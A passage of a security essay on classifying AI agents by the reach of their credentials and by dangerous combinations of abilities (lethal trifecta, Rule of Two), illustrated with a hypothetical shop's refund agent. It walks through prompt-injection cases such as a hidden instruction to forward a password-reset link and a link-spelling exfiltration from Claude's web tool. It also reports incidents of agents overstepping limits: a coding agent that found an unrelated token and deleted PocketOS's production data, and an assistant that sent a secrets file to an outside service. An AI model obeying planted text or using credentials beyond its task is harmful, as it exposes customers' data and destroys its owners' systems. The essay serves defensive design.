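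Scoring each agent individually removes that problem, but it still puts all the shop's agents in the same tier. The drafting agent reads customers' orders, so it also scores 3 for data sensitivity if the shop counts personal data as regulated. The agents that summarise public news share a memory, and if that memory lasts, they score 3 for persistence. Both deployments end up in Tier 3 with the refund agent, although the news agents could do far less harm than the other two. Requiring human approval for every action of the refund agent would lower its autonomy score from 3 to 1 but leave it in Tier 3.

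### Is ARC too strict?

ARC's creators expect objections to the rule that one high score is enough for the top tier. They accept that strict rules could discourage useful but risky products, such as the software that the UK's National Health Service uses to take notes during consultations. But they argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. They add that if organisations identify high-risk properties early, developers can build in safeguards, and their products will be better prepared for binding laws later.

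The reply is a good argument against averaging, because a physical agent's power to injure someone does not shrink when it works alone and handles little data. But it does not help a company with thirty agents in Tier 3 decide which to examine first. ARC could keep its rule against offsetting and either reserve the score of 3 for more extreme cases or divide Tier 3 by how much harm an agent could do. Long-term memory alone would then no longer have the same effect on an agent's class as the power to move money.

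The twelve dimensions also omit credentials. System reach covers which systems an agent can use, and action authority covers what kind of action it can take, but neither covers what the agent's accounts permit inside those systems. Leaked credentials appear only in a separate checklist for coding assistants. If the shop replaced the refund agent's read-only database account with an administrator's login that could create new accounts, every score in the table could stay the same.

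## Classifying agents by what their credentials reach

Some security engineers would start with the permissions attached to an agent's credentials, which ARC leaves out. They work out what the surrounding services would let the agent do, whatever its tools are meant for, because a payments service, for example, checks only the key that comes with a request.

### An agent that found its own token

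In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It needed a token to do that and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

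PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains. But Railway, its cloud provider, did not restrict tokens by operation, so it could also delete production data. The deletion took nine seconds and included the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume as the data. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, Railway recovered the data after two days, and many readers thought PocketOS shared the blame.

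The token's permissions determined what the agent could destroy, whoever was to blame. A reviewer who classified the agent by purpose would probably have put it in a low class, since it was a coding assistant working in a test environment. Its written rules also warned against destructive commands. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines blast radius as whatever one mistake or compromise can affect before the next authorisation decision, and points out that a warning in the prompt does not reduce it. The shop's 200-euro limit is such a warning, so it does not reduce the blast radius either.

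Credentials often grant more access than the software holding them needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's analysis of cloud accounts that used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more access than they needed. Ordinary software leaves most of this excess access unused, but agents are more likely to use it. In tests across 544 scenarios, also cited there, six of eleven agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, even though a less privileged one would have been enough. In Goel's small experiment, the agent opened a command shell in four of ten runs of a task that only required reading and writing files.

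### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Ambient authority is authority that a program can use because of where it runs or which account it runs under. Nobody grants it for a particular action, and the program does not have to choose it. The API keys that Goel's agents inherited from their cloud environment are an example. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), an agent's sub-agents and connected tool servers inherit such keys too.

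A sandbox does not always limit what an agent can do. In one of Goel's scenarios, an agent runs in an isolated container but can start the company's deployment pipeline, the automated process that tests new code and puts it into service. The pipeline runs with production credentials, so an agent that can also edit the pipeline's scripts can do almost anything those credentials allow without ever holding them.

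*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of what goes wrong. It describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could name a file in which the compiler would save debugging output. The operators had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

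Nobody had broken any rule, and the code had been correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources. It had the user's permissions for the user's files and the operators' permissions for the statistics, but no way to specify which to use. The engineers added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sets of permissions. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file grew until they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

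The refund agent is a confused deputy, like the compiler. A customer is entitled to ask about one order, but the agent looks it up with an account that can read all of them. If an email names somebody else's order, the database will still return it, because it checks only whether the agent has permission to read it. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article by the security vendor Semgrep, predicts that agents will make such deputies more common.

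Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. A user would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of a name, and the compiler could then write only to a file that the user was allowed to change. The shop could use an ordinary program to match each email to an order and give the agent a token that permits access to that order and one refund up to the order's price. The agent could not then open another customer's record.

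The analogy is limited because planted text can change an agent's purpose, whereas the compiler always had a definite purpose for each file it wrote and only lacked a way to express it. A hijacked agent with a choice of tokens would use whichever one the attacker wanted, so the token has to come from a program that doesn't follow instructions in the email.

Capabilities also suit narrow jobs better than open-ended ones. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant with a broad GitHub token. In every repository its user can access, it can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write. Summarising the open issues of one repository requires only two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that repository would have prevented a reported attack in which planted text made an agent publish private code. But the user might next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires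 write access, and then to work in another repository.

### Calculating reach

*CreepScope* (2026) separates the authority an agent has been explicitly granted, the authority it can reach through active credentials, and the authority it actually uses. Reachable authority is the best basis for classification because the other two can understate risk. Judged by use, the refund agent might look harmless on a quiet day, when it reads thirty orders and pays out 600 euros. A list of grants omits whatever the granted credentials lead to. PocketOS, for example, never gave its agent the Railway token, so only the agent's reachable authority includes it.

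Parkinson and colleagues define this as effective authority, the set of operations on resources that an agent can bring about, either directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. A rater can work it out as follows:

1. List the credentials the agent holds, including any it inherits from its environment.
2. List every resource those credentials open, and whether the agent can read it or change it.
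3. Search those resources for further credentials, such as keys in files, tokens in logs and login links in messages.
4. Add any that the agent could use itself or send to somebody who could.
5. Return to step 2 with the longer list, and stop when a round adds nothing.

In symbols, with C₀ for the credentials the agent holds at the start:

Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ ∪ found(opened(Cₙ))

reach = opened(Cₙ), once Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ

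The method comes from the study of attacks on office networks. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) describes an "identity snowball attack". An attacker takes over Alice's computer, steals the login ticket stored there, and uses it on every machine she administers. Some of those machines store other people's tickets, which open more machines. *Heat-ray* represents this as a graph of machines, accounts and groups, with an arrow from each one to any other it could control. The attacker can reach anything the arrows lead to from the first machine. For an agent, the starting point is its credentials.

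Suppose the refund agent's email address is also the login for the shop's courier account and its website's administration panel, and neither requires a second proof of identity. A stranger opens the panel's login page, enters that email address and clicks "forgot password". The panel sends a reset link to the agent's mailbox. The stranger then emails the agent a complaint containing a hidden instruction to forward the latest message from the panel. If the agent obeys, the stranger can choose a new password and take over the panel.

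| Round | Credentials added | What they open | Credentials found there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mailbox token, payments key, database account | All mail to the shop, email to any address, refunds of any size, every customer's record | Reset links for the courier account and the administration panel |
| 2 | Courier and panel logins | Parcel labels and delivery addresses; prices, orders and staff accounts | A key for the newsletter service, in the panel's settings |
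| 3 | Newsletter key | Messages to every subscriber | None |

The agent has no browser, so it cannot open a reset link, but the link still counts toward its reach because the agent can send it to someone who has one. The shop's drafting agent reads the same mailbox but can neither open the links nor send them, so they add nothing to its reach unless an employee sends a draft without reading it.

### How the class changes

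To assign a class, the shop must judge how bad it would be to lose control of what is on the agent's reach list. It can use the three impact levels of FIPS 199 for this. FIPS 199 already requires a password file to be protected as strongly as the information it unlocks. The reach calculation repeats that step, from each credential to what it unlocks, until nothing is left to add.

| What the rater counts | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Class |
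|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tools as the shop intends them: one order per email, refunds up to 200 euros | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| The three credentials the agent holds | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| Everything within reach | Moderate | High | High | High |
| Everything within reach after repairs | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The third row is rated high because anyone who controls the panel can change every price, delete the catalogue and lock out the staff. An online-only shop could then no longer do business. The messages that give access to the panel were already in the mailbox, but nobody had thought of them as credentials.

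The repairs in the last row are fairly simple. The shop sends password resets to an address that the agent cannot read, and replaces the database account with tokens that each give access to one order. It also has the payments service enforce the 200-euro limit and a cap on the daily total. Without the daily cap, five hundred invented complaints could still cost the shop 100,000 euros. The agent drops two classes, but its rating on an autonomy scale would not change, because its model, instructions and level of autonomy stay the same.

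### Five properties of a credential

Two agents can reach the same resources through credentials of very different quality, so a rater should record five properties of each credential. The last column assumes the shop keeps its credentials in the server's settings.

| Property | What the rater needs to find out | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which operations the service accepts, and on which resources | Refunds of any size; every customer's record |
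| Lifetime | When the credential stops working | The mailbox token lasts until someone revokes it |
| Storage | Which people and programs can read it | Every tool on the server can |
| Owner | Who would notice misuse and could revoke it | The shop, but no named person |
| Shared or delegated | Whether others use it, and whether it carries one user's limits or the whole company's | It carries the shop's authority, whichever customer is writing |

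A credential's scope matters most, and the rater has to learn it from the service that accepts the credential, because a label such as "domain token" shows only its intended use. Crane writes that Railway's screen for creating tokens gave no warning of what the tokens could do.

The way credentials are stored can extend an agent's reach even when no one grants it more access. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* reports a case that the security company NordLayer found. A project's instructions directed a coding assistant to a configuration file for one access token. The file also contained production passwords, a token for a personnel system and credentials for a business intelligence service. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When it worked in a fresh copy of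 the project without the file, it read all of the computer's environment variables instead. A credential broker would have kept these secrets from the assistant, but a broker does not reduce what an agent can do with a credential that the broker attaches for it.

Long-lived credentials can still be exploited years after they leak. SC Media's *Gemini hacked three companies* cites figures from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets. Of the exposed secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026.

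Parkinson and colleagues propose leases, under which an agent could hold extra read access for up to 60 minutes and extra write access for up to 20. They have illustrated the idea only with a short simulation, and they concede that a disclosure can happen in seconds. A 20-minute lease would have left enough time for the PocketOS deletion, but it would have ensured that no working token remained in an unrelated file. *CreepScope* offers a way to measure this leftover access by subtracting what the rest of the task needs from what the agent can still reach.

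Who owns a credential affects how long an incident lasts, but not what the agent can reach. If the payments key has no named owner, staff may spend the first hour of an incident finding out who is allowed to cancel it.

The difference between sharing and delegating matters most when agents hand work to each other. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that if every agent passes on no more than its own scope and remaining risk budget, the possible damage never grows along the chain. An attacker who takes over a helper then gets no more than the scope and budget that helper received. The guarantee fails if any agent passes on its own token whole, as the coding assistant with the powerful GitHub token did in Sotiropoulos's example.

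I would let scope and storage set the class, since they determine what is on the list.

 Lifetime and ownership are better suited to ranking agents within a class, because they affect how long the damage can go on.

### AgentRiskBOM: a record of authority

Software companies often publish a bill of materials, a list of a program's components, so that customers can check them for known flaws. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, June 2026) proposes a similar document, with ten groups of fields, for what an agent is allowed to do.

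| Group | What it records | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Owner, purpose, version, environment, importance to the business | Customer support, live system |
| Model | Provider, model, version, hosting | Whichever model the shop rents |
| Prompt and policy | Fingerprints of the prompts, control of changes, defences against injection | The 200-euro rule, as text |
| Tools | Source, description, permissions, side effects, risk tier | Refunds and outgoing email, both hard to undo |
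| Memory and data | Data sources, sensitivity, retention | Customer records; no memory between emails |
| Orchestration | Framework, maximum steps, access to code, browser and network | No code execution, no browser |
| Autonomy and authority | Autonomy level, highest tool tier, approvals, emergency stop | Approval above 200 euros |
| Other agents | Delegation, shared memory, trust between agents | None |
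| Audit | Logs of prompts, tool calls, retrieval, approvals and memory | Tool calls only |
| Provenance | Who or what produced the record, when, and with what signature | Date and signature |

The record also covers the scope and storage of credentials and whether anyone replaces them regularly. A program then computes a score out of 100 from six inputs: autonomy level, highest tool-risk tier, data sensitivity, external exposure, memory persistence and governance weakness.

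Dutta and Moharir used documentation to fill in records for 13 open-source agents. These include coding assistants such as Aider and OpenHands, agents that answer from a collection of documents, such as PrivateGPT, and multi-agent systems such as MetaGPT. Seven fell into what Dutta and Moharir call the high-risk quadrant, with an autonomy level of at least A3 and a tool of at least tier T4. The scores averaged 53.5, and only AutoGPT, at 71, reached the "High" band. At least six agents were therefore high-risk by quadrant but not by score, so a company would have to decide which result to base its controls on.

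The researchers also tested whether the format exposes changes in authority. They made up to three random changes to each record, 33 in total, such as adding a tool, raising the autonomy level or removing an approval. A comparison program found every change and identified its type correctly. Such a comparison is useful for a company that wants to hold an update until someone has reviewed it, but the test was easy because the program compares the same fields that the researchers altered. The program would not detect a token that gained new powers at the provider while the record stayed the same.

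A second scoring formula with different weights ranked the 13 agents in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. That is respectable for deciding which agent to review first. But the two formulas gave the same label, out of five possible, to only six of the agents (46%). That is poor agreement for a scheme in which the label determines the controls, since the other seven agents would get different controls depending on the formula. Both formulas came from the same researchers and used the same records, so the correlation shows only that the order doesn't depend heavily on the weights. Dutta and Moharir recommend using the score to set priorities and say that human reviewers need to calibrate the labels.

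More fundamentally, the score is a poor measure of reach because it counts broad credentials only as part of governance weakness, along with missing logs, uncontrolled prompt changes and the lack of an emergency stop. The refund agent's payments key already counts as too broad, so replacing it with a key to the shop's entire bank account might raise the score little or not at all. A payroll agent that needs all of its access would not count as having overbroad credentials. The record contains much of the information needed to calculate reach, but the scoring program does not calculate it.

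### How failures spread between agents

An agent can also affect systems it has no credentials for, if other agents act on its output. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, July 2026), written with banks in mind, models this as a graph. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the second uses the first one's output or calls it as a tool. When an agent fails its tests, the paper's system blocks every agent that the arrows lead to, however many steps away.

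The researchers simulated 17 agents with 15 dependencies between them and made a top-tier trading agent fail. The rule blocked six other agents, including a low-tier report formatter three steps away, and left ten running. The formatter would do little harm by itself, but it would have passed on figures that depended on the failed agent. The simulation confirms that the rule works as intended, but it cannot show how often real failures spread this way, because the researchers specified both the dependencies and the failure.

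Each agent also has a tier of its own, which does not depend on its position in the graph:

R = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

Impact ranges from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. Each tool adds between 0.5 points, for reading internal data, and 5 points, for an irreversible action, with tool points capped at 20. A score of 28.5 or more means Tier 1, the highest, and a score below 15.2 means Tier 3. The refund agent has an impact of 7, an autonomy of 4 and 11.5 tool points, which gives it a score of 21.4 and puts it in Tier 2. Its refund tool adds 5 points whether the key permits 200 euros or 4,000, so the credential affects the score only if the rater considers it when choosing the impact.

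A large number of tools can raise an agent's tier by itself, although Narayanan and Nagaraj state that it never can. Their claim holds for their example, a read-only indexer that stays in Tier 3 with 60 tools. But an agent with an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 4 scores 26 with ten tools for reading internal data, which is Tier 2. With forty such tools it scores 32, which is Tier 1.

The arrows are also better suited to tracing bad output than misused authority. Suppose the shop moves payments to a separate billing agent, which the refund agent calls as a tool. The arrow then runs from the billing agent to the refund agent, showing that a fault in billing would block refunds. But a hijacked refund agent can do harm in the opposite direction, by ordering payments through the billing agent's key. A second arrow for the order would create a loop, which the model can handle only by making a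 separate copy of each agent for every pass. A reach calculation is simpler because it treats the billing agent as another resource that the refund agent can use.

### The cost of a map

The calculation is quick, but gathering the data for it can take much more work. Dunagan and colleagues analysed an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines, and their program took just under a minute to find the connections most worth cutting. The data on logins, administrator rights and network addresses came from three in-house systems that had taken several person-years to build. The shop, with three credentials and a handful of services, could probably draw its map in an afternoon. A large company with hundreds of agents would need software that reads permissions from every service it uses, including those that do not publish them clearly.

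Some of an agent's access is hard to map. A tool server may keep a token from an earlier session, and a deputy may act for the agent with authority that no one has recorded. Parkinson and colleagues propose a central credential issuer to track this authority, but acknowledge that it can track only what it has issued. They describe sound accounting of authority as an open research question.

Agents can sometimes use credentials from outside the organisation's systems. SC Media's article describes a security test in May 2026 in which Google's Gemini broke into three companies, in two cases with working credentials from public code repositories. OpenAI reviewed its own models' activity and found a small number of cases in which they had used publicly exposed credentials on other services. An agent with open internet access may therefore be able to use more credentials than those it is listed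 as holding. The refund agent has no browser, so the map of what its credentials reach is finite.

Underestimating a credential's reach in the map does more harm than overestimating it. An overestimate leads to some unnecessary reviews, but an underestimate, as *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026) points out, moves the most important asset down the list. A rater who cannot find out what a token permits should therefore assume that it permits everything the service offers, as Railway's tokens did.

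### Possible damage and likely damage

A fair objection to this view is that it measures only what could happen, not how likely it is. The refund agent and an agent that reads only staff memos would be in the same class if they held the same credentials, however much their exposure differs. Classifying by reach also treats a chain of four unlikely steps the same as a single easy step. The password-reset route, for example, works only if a stranger guesses which services use the mailbox, the agent obeys the planted instruction, and nobody notices the reset in time.

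The objection is more serious in a large organisation, where almost everything may connect to almost everything else. Dunagan and colleagues found that an attacker who took over almost any machine in the organisation they studied could then take over many others. If agents' credentials are as interconnected as that organisation's logins were, a strict reach rule would put nearly every agent in the top class, as ARC does by a different method.

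In the same study, removing the connections that the program recommended removing, such as outdated privileges and unnecessary logins by powerful accounts, cut the number of machines from which a large-scale attack could start by 96%. An administrator needed only a few hours to choose among the recommendations. Reach is therefore more useful for finding the few credentials worth restricting than for classifying agents that still have unnecessary access. Raters can also record how many customer records and euros each agent can reach, to distinguish agents in the same class.

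No attacker took part in the PocketOS deletion, so low exposure alone is not a strong reason to treat an agent as low risk. An agent that reads only staff memos can still misunderstand one, and its credentials then determine how much damage it can do. It makes sense for the shop to base the impact rating on what the agent's credentials can reach, instead of on the list of stored information, and to keep rating exposure separately.

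## Classifying agents by combinations of abilities

An agent can leak private data, such as customer records, only if it can both read the data and send it out, for instance by email. A rater who scores reach and exposure separately may not notice whether an agent has both abilities at the same time. Some security engineers therefore classify an agent by the combination of abilities it has in one session, the stretch of work during which the model keeps reading the same growing prompt.

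### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalizes the argument. A system has a set of abilities and some rules, each of which lists abilities that together make something else possible. The closure of a set of abilities, written cl, contains everything the system can reach from that set by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Computing it resembles the reach calculation for credentials, except that one step may need several abilities at once. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden result.

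Let u₁ be reading customer records, u₂ sending email to strangers, and f a leak, which is forbidden. With the single rule {u₁, u₂} → f:

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Two abilities can each pass inspection alone but fail together, so a company that approves tools one at a time has no guarantee that an agent holding all of them is safe. Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set of abilities is safe, so removing an ability never creates a new danger in this model.

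Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old. The theorem doesn't identify the dangerous combinations, so someone has to list them first. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded agent runs included a step that required several prerequisites together. These were ordinary steps in ordinary tasks, so the figure indicates that such dependencies are common but doesn't measure how many are harmful.

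### The lethal trifecta

The best-known dangerous combination comes from Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent all three of these abilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry data out

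Planted text can then make the agent fetch the data and send it to the attacker. Sometimes a single connector supplies all three abilities. Willison (2026) describes a demonstration with the connector for Supabase, a database service. A developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains an instruction to copy a private table of access tokens into a new message on the same ticket. The assistant can do this because its database account bypasses the usual limits on which rows it may read. The attacker then reads the message, so the attack works without the assistant sending an email or opening a web page.

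Willison does not trust filters to prevent this. Vendors often advertise that their products catch 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in web security because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule and broadens its terms. The name comes from a 2019 guideline for Google's Chromium browser that code should combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

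| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Untrusted content | A: can process untrustworthy inputs | Email from anyone |
| Access | Private data | B: can access sensitive systems or private data | Customer records and the payments service |
| Output | External communication | C: can change state or communicate externally | Refunds, and email to any address |

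Meta allows an agent at most two of the three properties in one session. If a task needs all three and the agent cannot restart with an empty prompt, Meta requires supervision by a person who approves actions or by another reliable check. The refund agent has all three properties, so it breaks both rules. The agents that summarise public news have no access to private data or important systems, so both rules put them in the lower class. ARC, by contrast, placed both deployments in its top tier.

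### How removing one element blocks theft

The theft of the shop's customer records takes three steps:

1. A stranger's email, with its fake notice from the fraud team, enters the prompt.
2. The agent follows the notice and requests five hundred records, which the harness adds to the prompt.
3. The agent emails the records to the stranger.

Without A, the agent reads only messages from trusted senders, and the notice never reaches the model. Without B, the database rejects the request, so there is nothing to send. Without C, the records enter the prompt but the stranger never receives them. Each step depends on the one before, so blocking any of them stops the theft. Like the 200-euro limit, the block has to be outside the model, for example in the database's permissions or the mail server's settings.

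Willison considers the outgoing channel the easiest of the three to cut without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI took this approach in 2026 with Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits outgoing network requests. Planted text can still distort an answer, but an attacker has fewer ways to get data out. The shop could set its mail server to send the agent's messages only to the address on the order.

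Outgoing channels are easy to overlook, however. Claude's web tool could leak personal data, although a rater would probably have labelled it as read-only. The tool could open only addresses typed by the user, returned by a search or found on a page it had already fetched. Willison recounts how Ayush Paul got past this limit with a website that offered one link for each letter of the alphabet. Instructions on the site told Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links, and each page visit revealed another letter. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic fixed the flaw.

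The order in which an agent gets its abilities also matters. Meta lets an agent start with A and C, browse the web, and then switch permanently to working with private data, with outgoing communication disabled. This prevents theft because the agent can never send data out while it has access to private data. The agent would also have to lose the ability to change internal systems, since instructions from the web may still be in its prompt.

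The reverse order is dangerous because an agent that has read private data still has it in the prompt after its access ends, and could send it once it gains an outgoing channel. Parkinson and colleagues make the properties "sticky", so a session keeps each one until somebody discards its context. In their simulation, a hijacked coding assistant reads eight private repositories, loses access to them and later asks to publish something. The system refuses because the private code may still be in the prompt. This version is simpler to enforce, but it would also forbid Meta's one-way switch, so it is stricter than preventing data theft alone requires.

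### Splitting the refund agent

The shop could divide the work between two agents, a reader and a payer. The reader receives one email at a time and fills in a form. The payer uses the form to look up the order, issue the refund and write to the customer. Whether this lowers the risk class depends on what the two agents pass to each other.

| Agent | A | B | C | Under the Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
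| Original refund agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs supervision |
| Reader | Yes | No | No | May run alone |
| Payer that receives a written summary | Yes, through the summary | Yes | Yes | Needs supervision |
| Payer that receives only the form | No | Yes | Yes | May run alone |

Suppose the form has an eight-digit order number, one of six reasons for the complaint, and an amount up to 200 euros in whole cents. It can carry at most:

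log₂(10⁸ × 6 × 20,001) ≈ 43 bits

That is about as much information as five characters of ordinary text, and a conventional program can reject anything that doesn't fit the fields. The stranger can therefore no longer send the payer a sentence, but adding a free-text field such as "summary" would make that possible again.

Tests of similar designs support the distinction. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) separated the agent that read untrusted content from the agent with dangerous tools. This made attacks 323 times less successful, and adding a structured format reduced successes to zero. However, 63.7% of the injections leaked into the first agent's summaries. The second agent did not act on them in those tests, but a better-crafted attack might succeed.

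Some tasks need more information than a form can hold. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) gives the example of an agent that arranges meetings and needs to know which times the other person prefers. In its solution, an isolated agent reads the emails and converts them into data of fixed types. *Twin Agent* (2026) instead lets the isolated agent pass on short hints. Allowing more hints makes the system more useful but less secure, and the design offers no formal guarantee. Tsao's *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta* describes a design that passes only typed data between isolated parts, and reports no leaks and 83–100% usefulness in a limited set of tests.

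Using several agents is not enough by itself. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of hospital software, describes a workflow that created one conversation at start-up and reused it for every request. An injection in one user's request could therefore retrieve another patient's report. For the same reason, the shop's reader needs a new session for each email and must not have access to the rest of the mailbox. The payer regains A if the order records it reads include customers' delivery notes, so a program needs to remove those notes first.

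Spera's test pools the abilities of a group of agents and assumes that they combine freely. By that test, the reader and the payer together are as dangerous as the original. The shop can classify the two separately only if something outside both agents enforces the form. Otherwise it should classify them as one agent.

The form can still carry a false claim or somebody else's order number, so an ordinary program has to check each request.

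### Damage without an outgoing channel

The trifecta covers only theft, but an attacker can destroy data without receiving it. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the Rule of Two because it also covers changes of state, but soon found a problem with Meta's diagram. It labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrusted input combined with the power to change things, which can do harm even where no private data is involved.

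Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B may change things freely only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

With this reply, the rule still holds, but B and C overlap. Any change serious enough to worry about takes place in a sensitive system, so an agent that can make such a change also has B. *Lethal Bifecta*, a set of notes on a March 2026 talk by Andrew Bullen, who leads AI security at the payments company Stripe, states the resulting condition as untrusted content plus a sensitive action. This shorter rule is easier to apply when the danger is damage rather than theft.

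The shop's drafting agent cannot send email, so it does not have the full trifecta. But it reads strangers' messages and holds a payments key that can issue refunds of up to 200 euros each. If it can use the key without approval, it meets Bullen's condition and, under Ayzenberg's reading, has all three of Meta's properties.

Even two conditions may be too many for some actions. Parkinson and colleagues allow a company to ban a single ability outright, such as deleting a repository. They recommend either banning any authority whose misuse can't be undone or requiring approval each time it is used.

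### Tool descriptions and memory

Tool descriptions also enter the prompt, so a malicious connector can plant instructions there without anyone sending an email. An agent that uses a stranger's connector may therefore have ability A even if it reads only staff memos. Parkinson and colleagues treat tool descriptions as potentially hostile. A rater can do the same by counting any description the company has not reviewed as untrusted input.

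Raters use a tool's description to decide what the tool can do. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that most skills in a public registry did not behave as described. The usual cause was careless documentation, but a small share of the skills combined several harmless-looking abilities into an attack. A single wrong label can cause a combination rule to misclassify an agent. If a tool that can reach the internet is labelled "no external channel", an agent with three of the rule's properties appears to have only two.

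Memory causes a different problem, because the Rule of Two applies to each session separately. *MemSecBench* (2026) describes a test in which an agent receives malicious content in one session and may store it in memory. In a second session, a user sets a harmless task with no attack text, but the agent may recall the stored content and act on it. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) found that such content affected later sessions in 30.8% to 92.5% of tests, depending on the agent and model.

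An agent's vulnerability depends partly on how its memory reaches the prompt. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two open-source agents and found Hermes much more vulnerable than OpenClaw. Hermes loads its stored memory into every new session, while OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the model calls a search tool.

Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* proposes persistent memory as a fourth dangerous ability. It seems simpler to treat memory as another way for an agent to gain A. Anything saved by a session that contained untrusted text is also untrusted, and so is every later session that reads it. The payer would then regain A if it could open notes the reader had saved about past complaints. The shop could avoid this by keeping no notes, or by having a person review them first.

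### Mistakes and weak supervision

An agent with B and C but no A satisfies the Rule of Two. Meta's example is an internal coding agent that can change production systems and runs with little human intervention, but reads only trusted data. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database could have fitted this description, and no attacker was involved in that deletion.

Meta states that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls it a supplement to least privilege, the principle of granting only the access a task needs. Willison also treats accidental damage as a separate problem. A classification therefore cannot rely on these rules alone. For example, the payroll agent would be in the lower class if it read only internal records, even though it could still do damage by mistake.

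The rule calls for supervision when an agent needs all three properties, but supervision is also unreliable. Meta notes that a user may blindly confirm a warning. Willison cites a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid developers each encountered one clearly dangerous command during a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. Approval also comes too late to prevent some harms. OpenAI points out that approving an outgoing message does not undo the agent's earlier reading of sensitive records or close other routes by which those records could leak.

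Anthropic's automatic reviewer would have blocked 89% of those commands, and no attacks succeeded in a separate test of planted instructions. One of the company's engineers joked that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta", but Willison wants more independent confirmation. Meta's rule applies only until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

### Why adding points gives a different answer

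AIVSS adds up ten factor scores, so each ability contributes the same amount whatever else the agent can do. If the shop gave outgoing email first to the news agents and then to the drafting agent, a sum would rise by the same number of points both times. The first change adds no risk of data theft, because the news agents have no private data, but the second completes the trifecta. ARC takes the highest score instead of a sum, but it still scores each dimension separately.

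Points can imitate a single combination rule. If A, B and C are worth one point each, a threshold of three reproduces the Rule of Two. This breaks down when a company has several rules. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a policy that forbids reading a database together with sending external email, and removes the email permission from any agent that would have both. Suppose the shop adopts this policy along with Bullen's rule. Let r, e, s and p be the points for reading records, sending email, reading strangers' text and paying refunds, and let t be the threshold for the high class. The shop would need:

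r + e ≥ t and s + p ≥ t, for the two forbidden pairs

r + s < t and e + p < t, for two pairs that neither rule forbids

The first line implies that the four values add up to at least 2t, and the second implies that they add up to less than 2t, so no choice of points can satisfy both.

Parkinson and colleagues offer a compromise that keeps a numerical scale. They add up the power of an agent's extra permissions, with 1 for reading and 3 for writing, and multiply the sum by:

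1 / (1 − φ)

Here φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. The multiplier is 1.5 when the session has one of Meta's three properties and 3 when it has two, and the system blocks the third. In the researchers' example, an assistant reads public comments. Reading a public project's code then counts as 1.5 units a minute, and both reading and changing it counts as 12. A plain sum would give 1 and 4. The researchers concede that the weights are arbitrary, but the scale shows when an agent is one step away from a forbidden combination.

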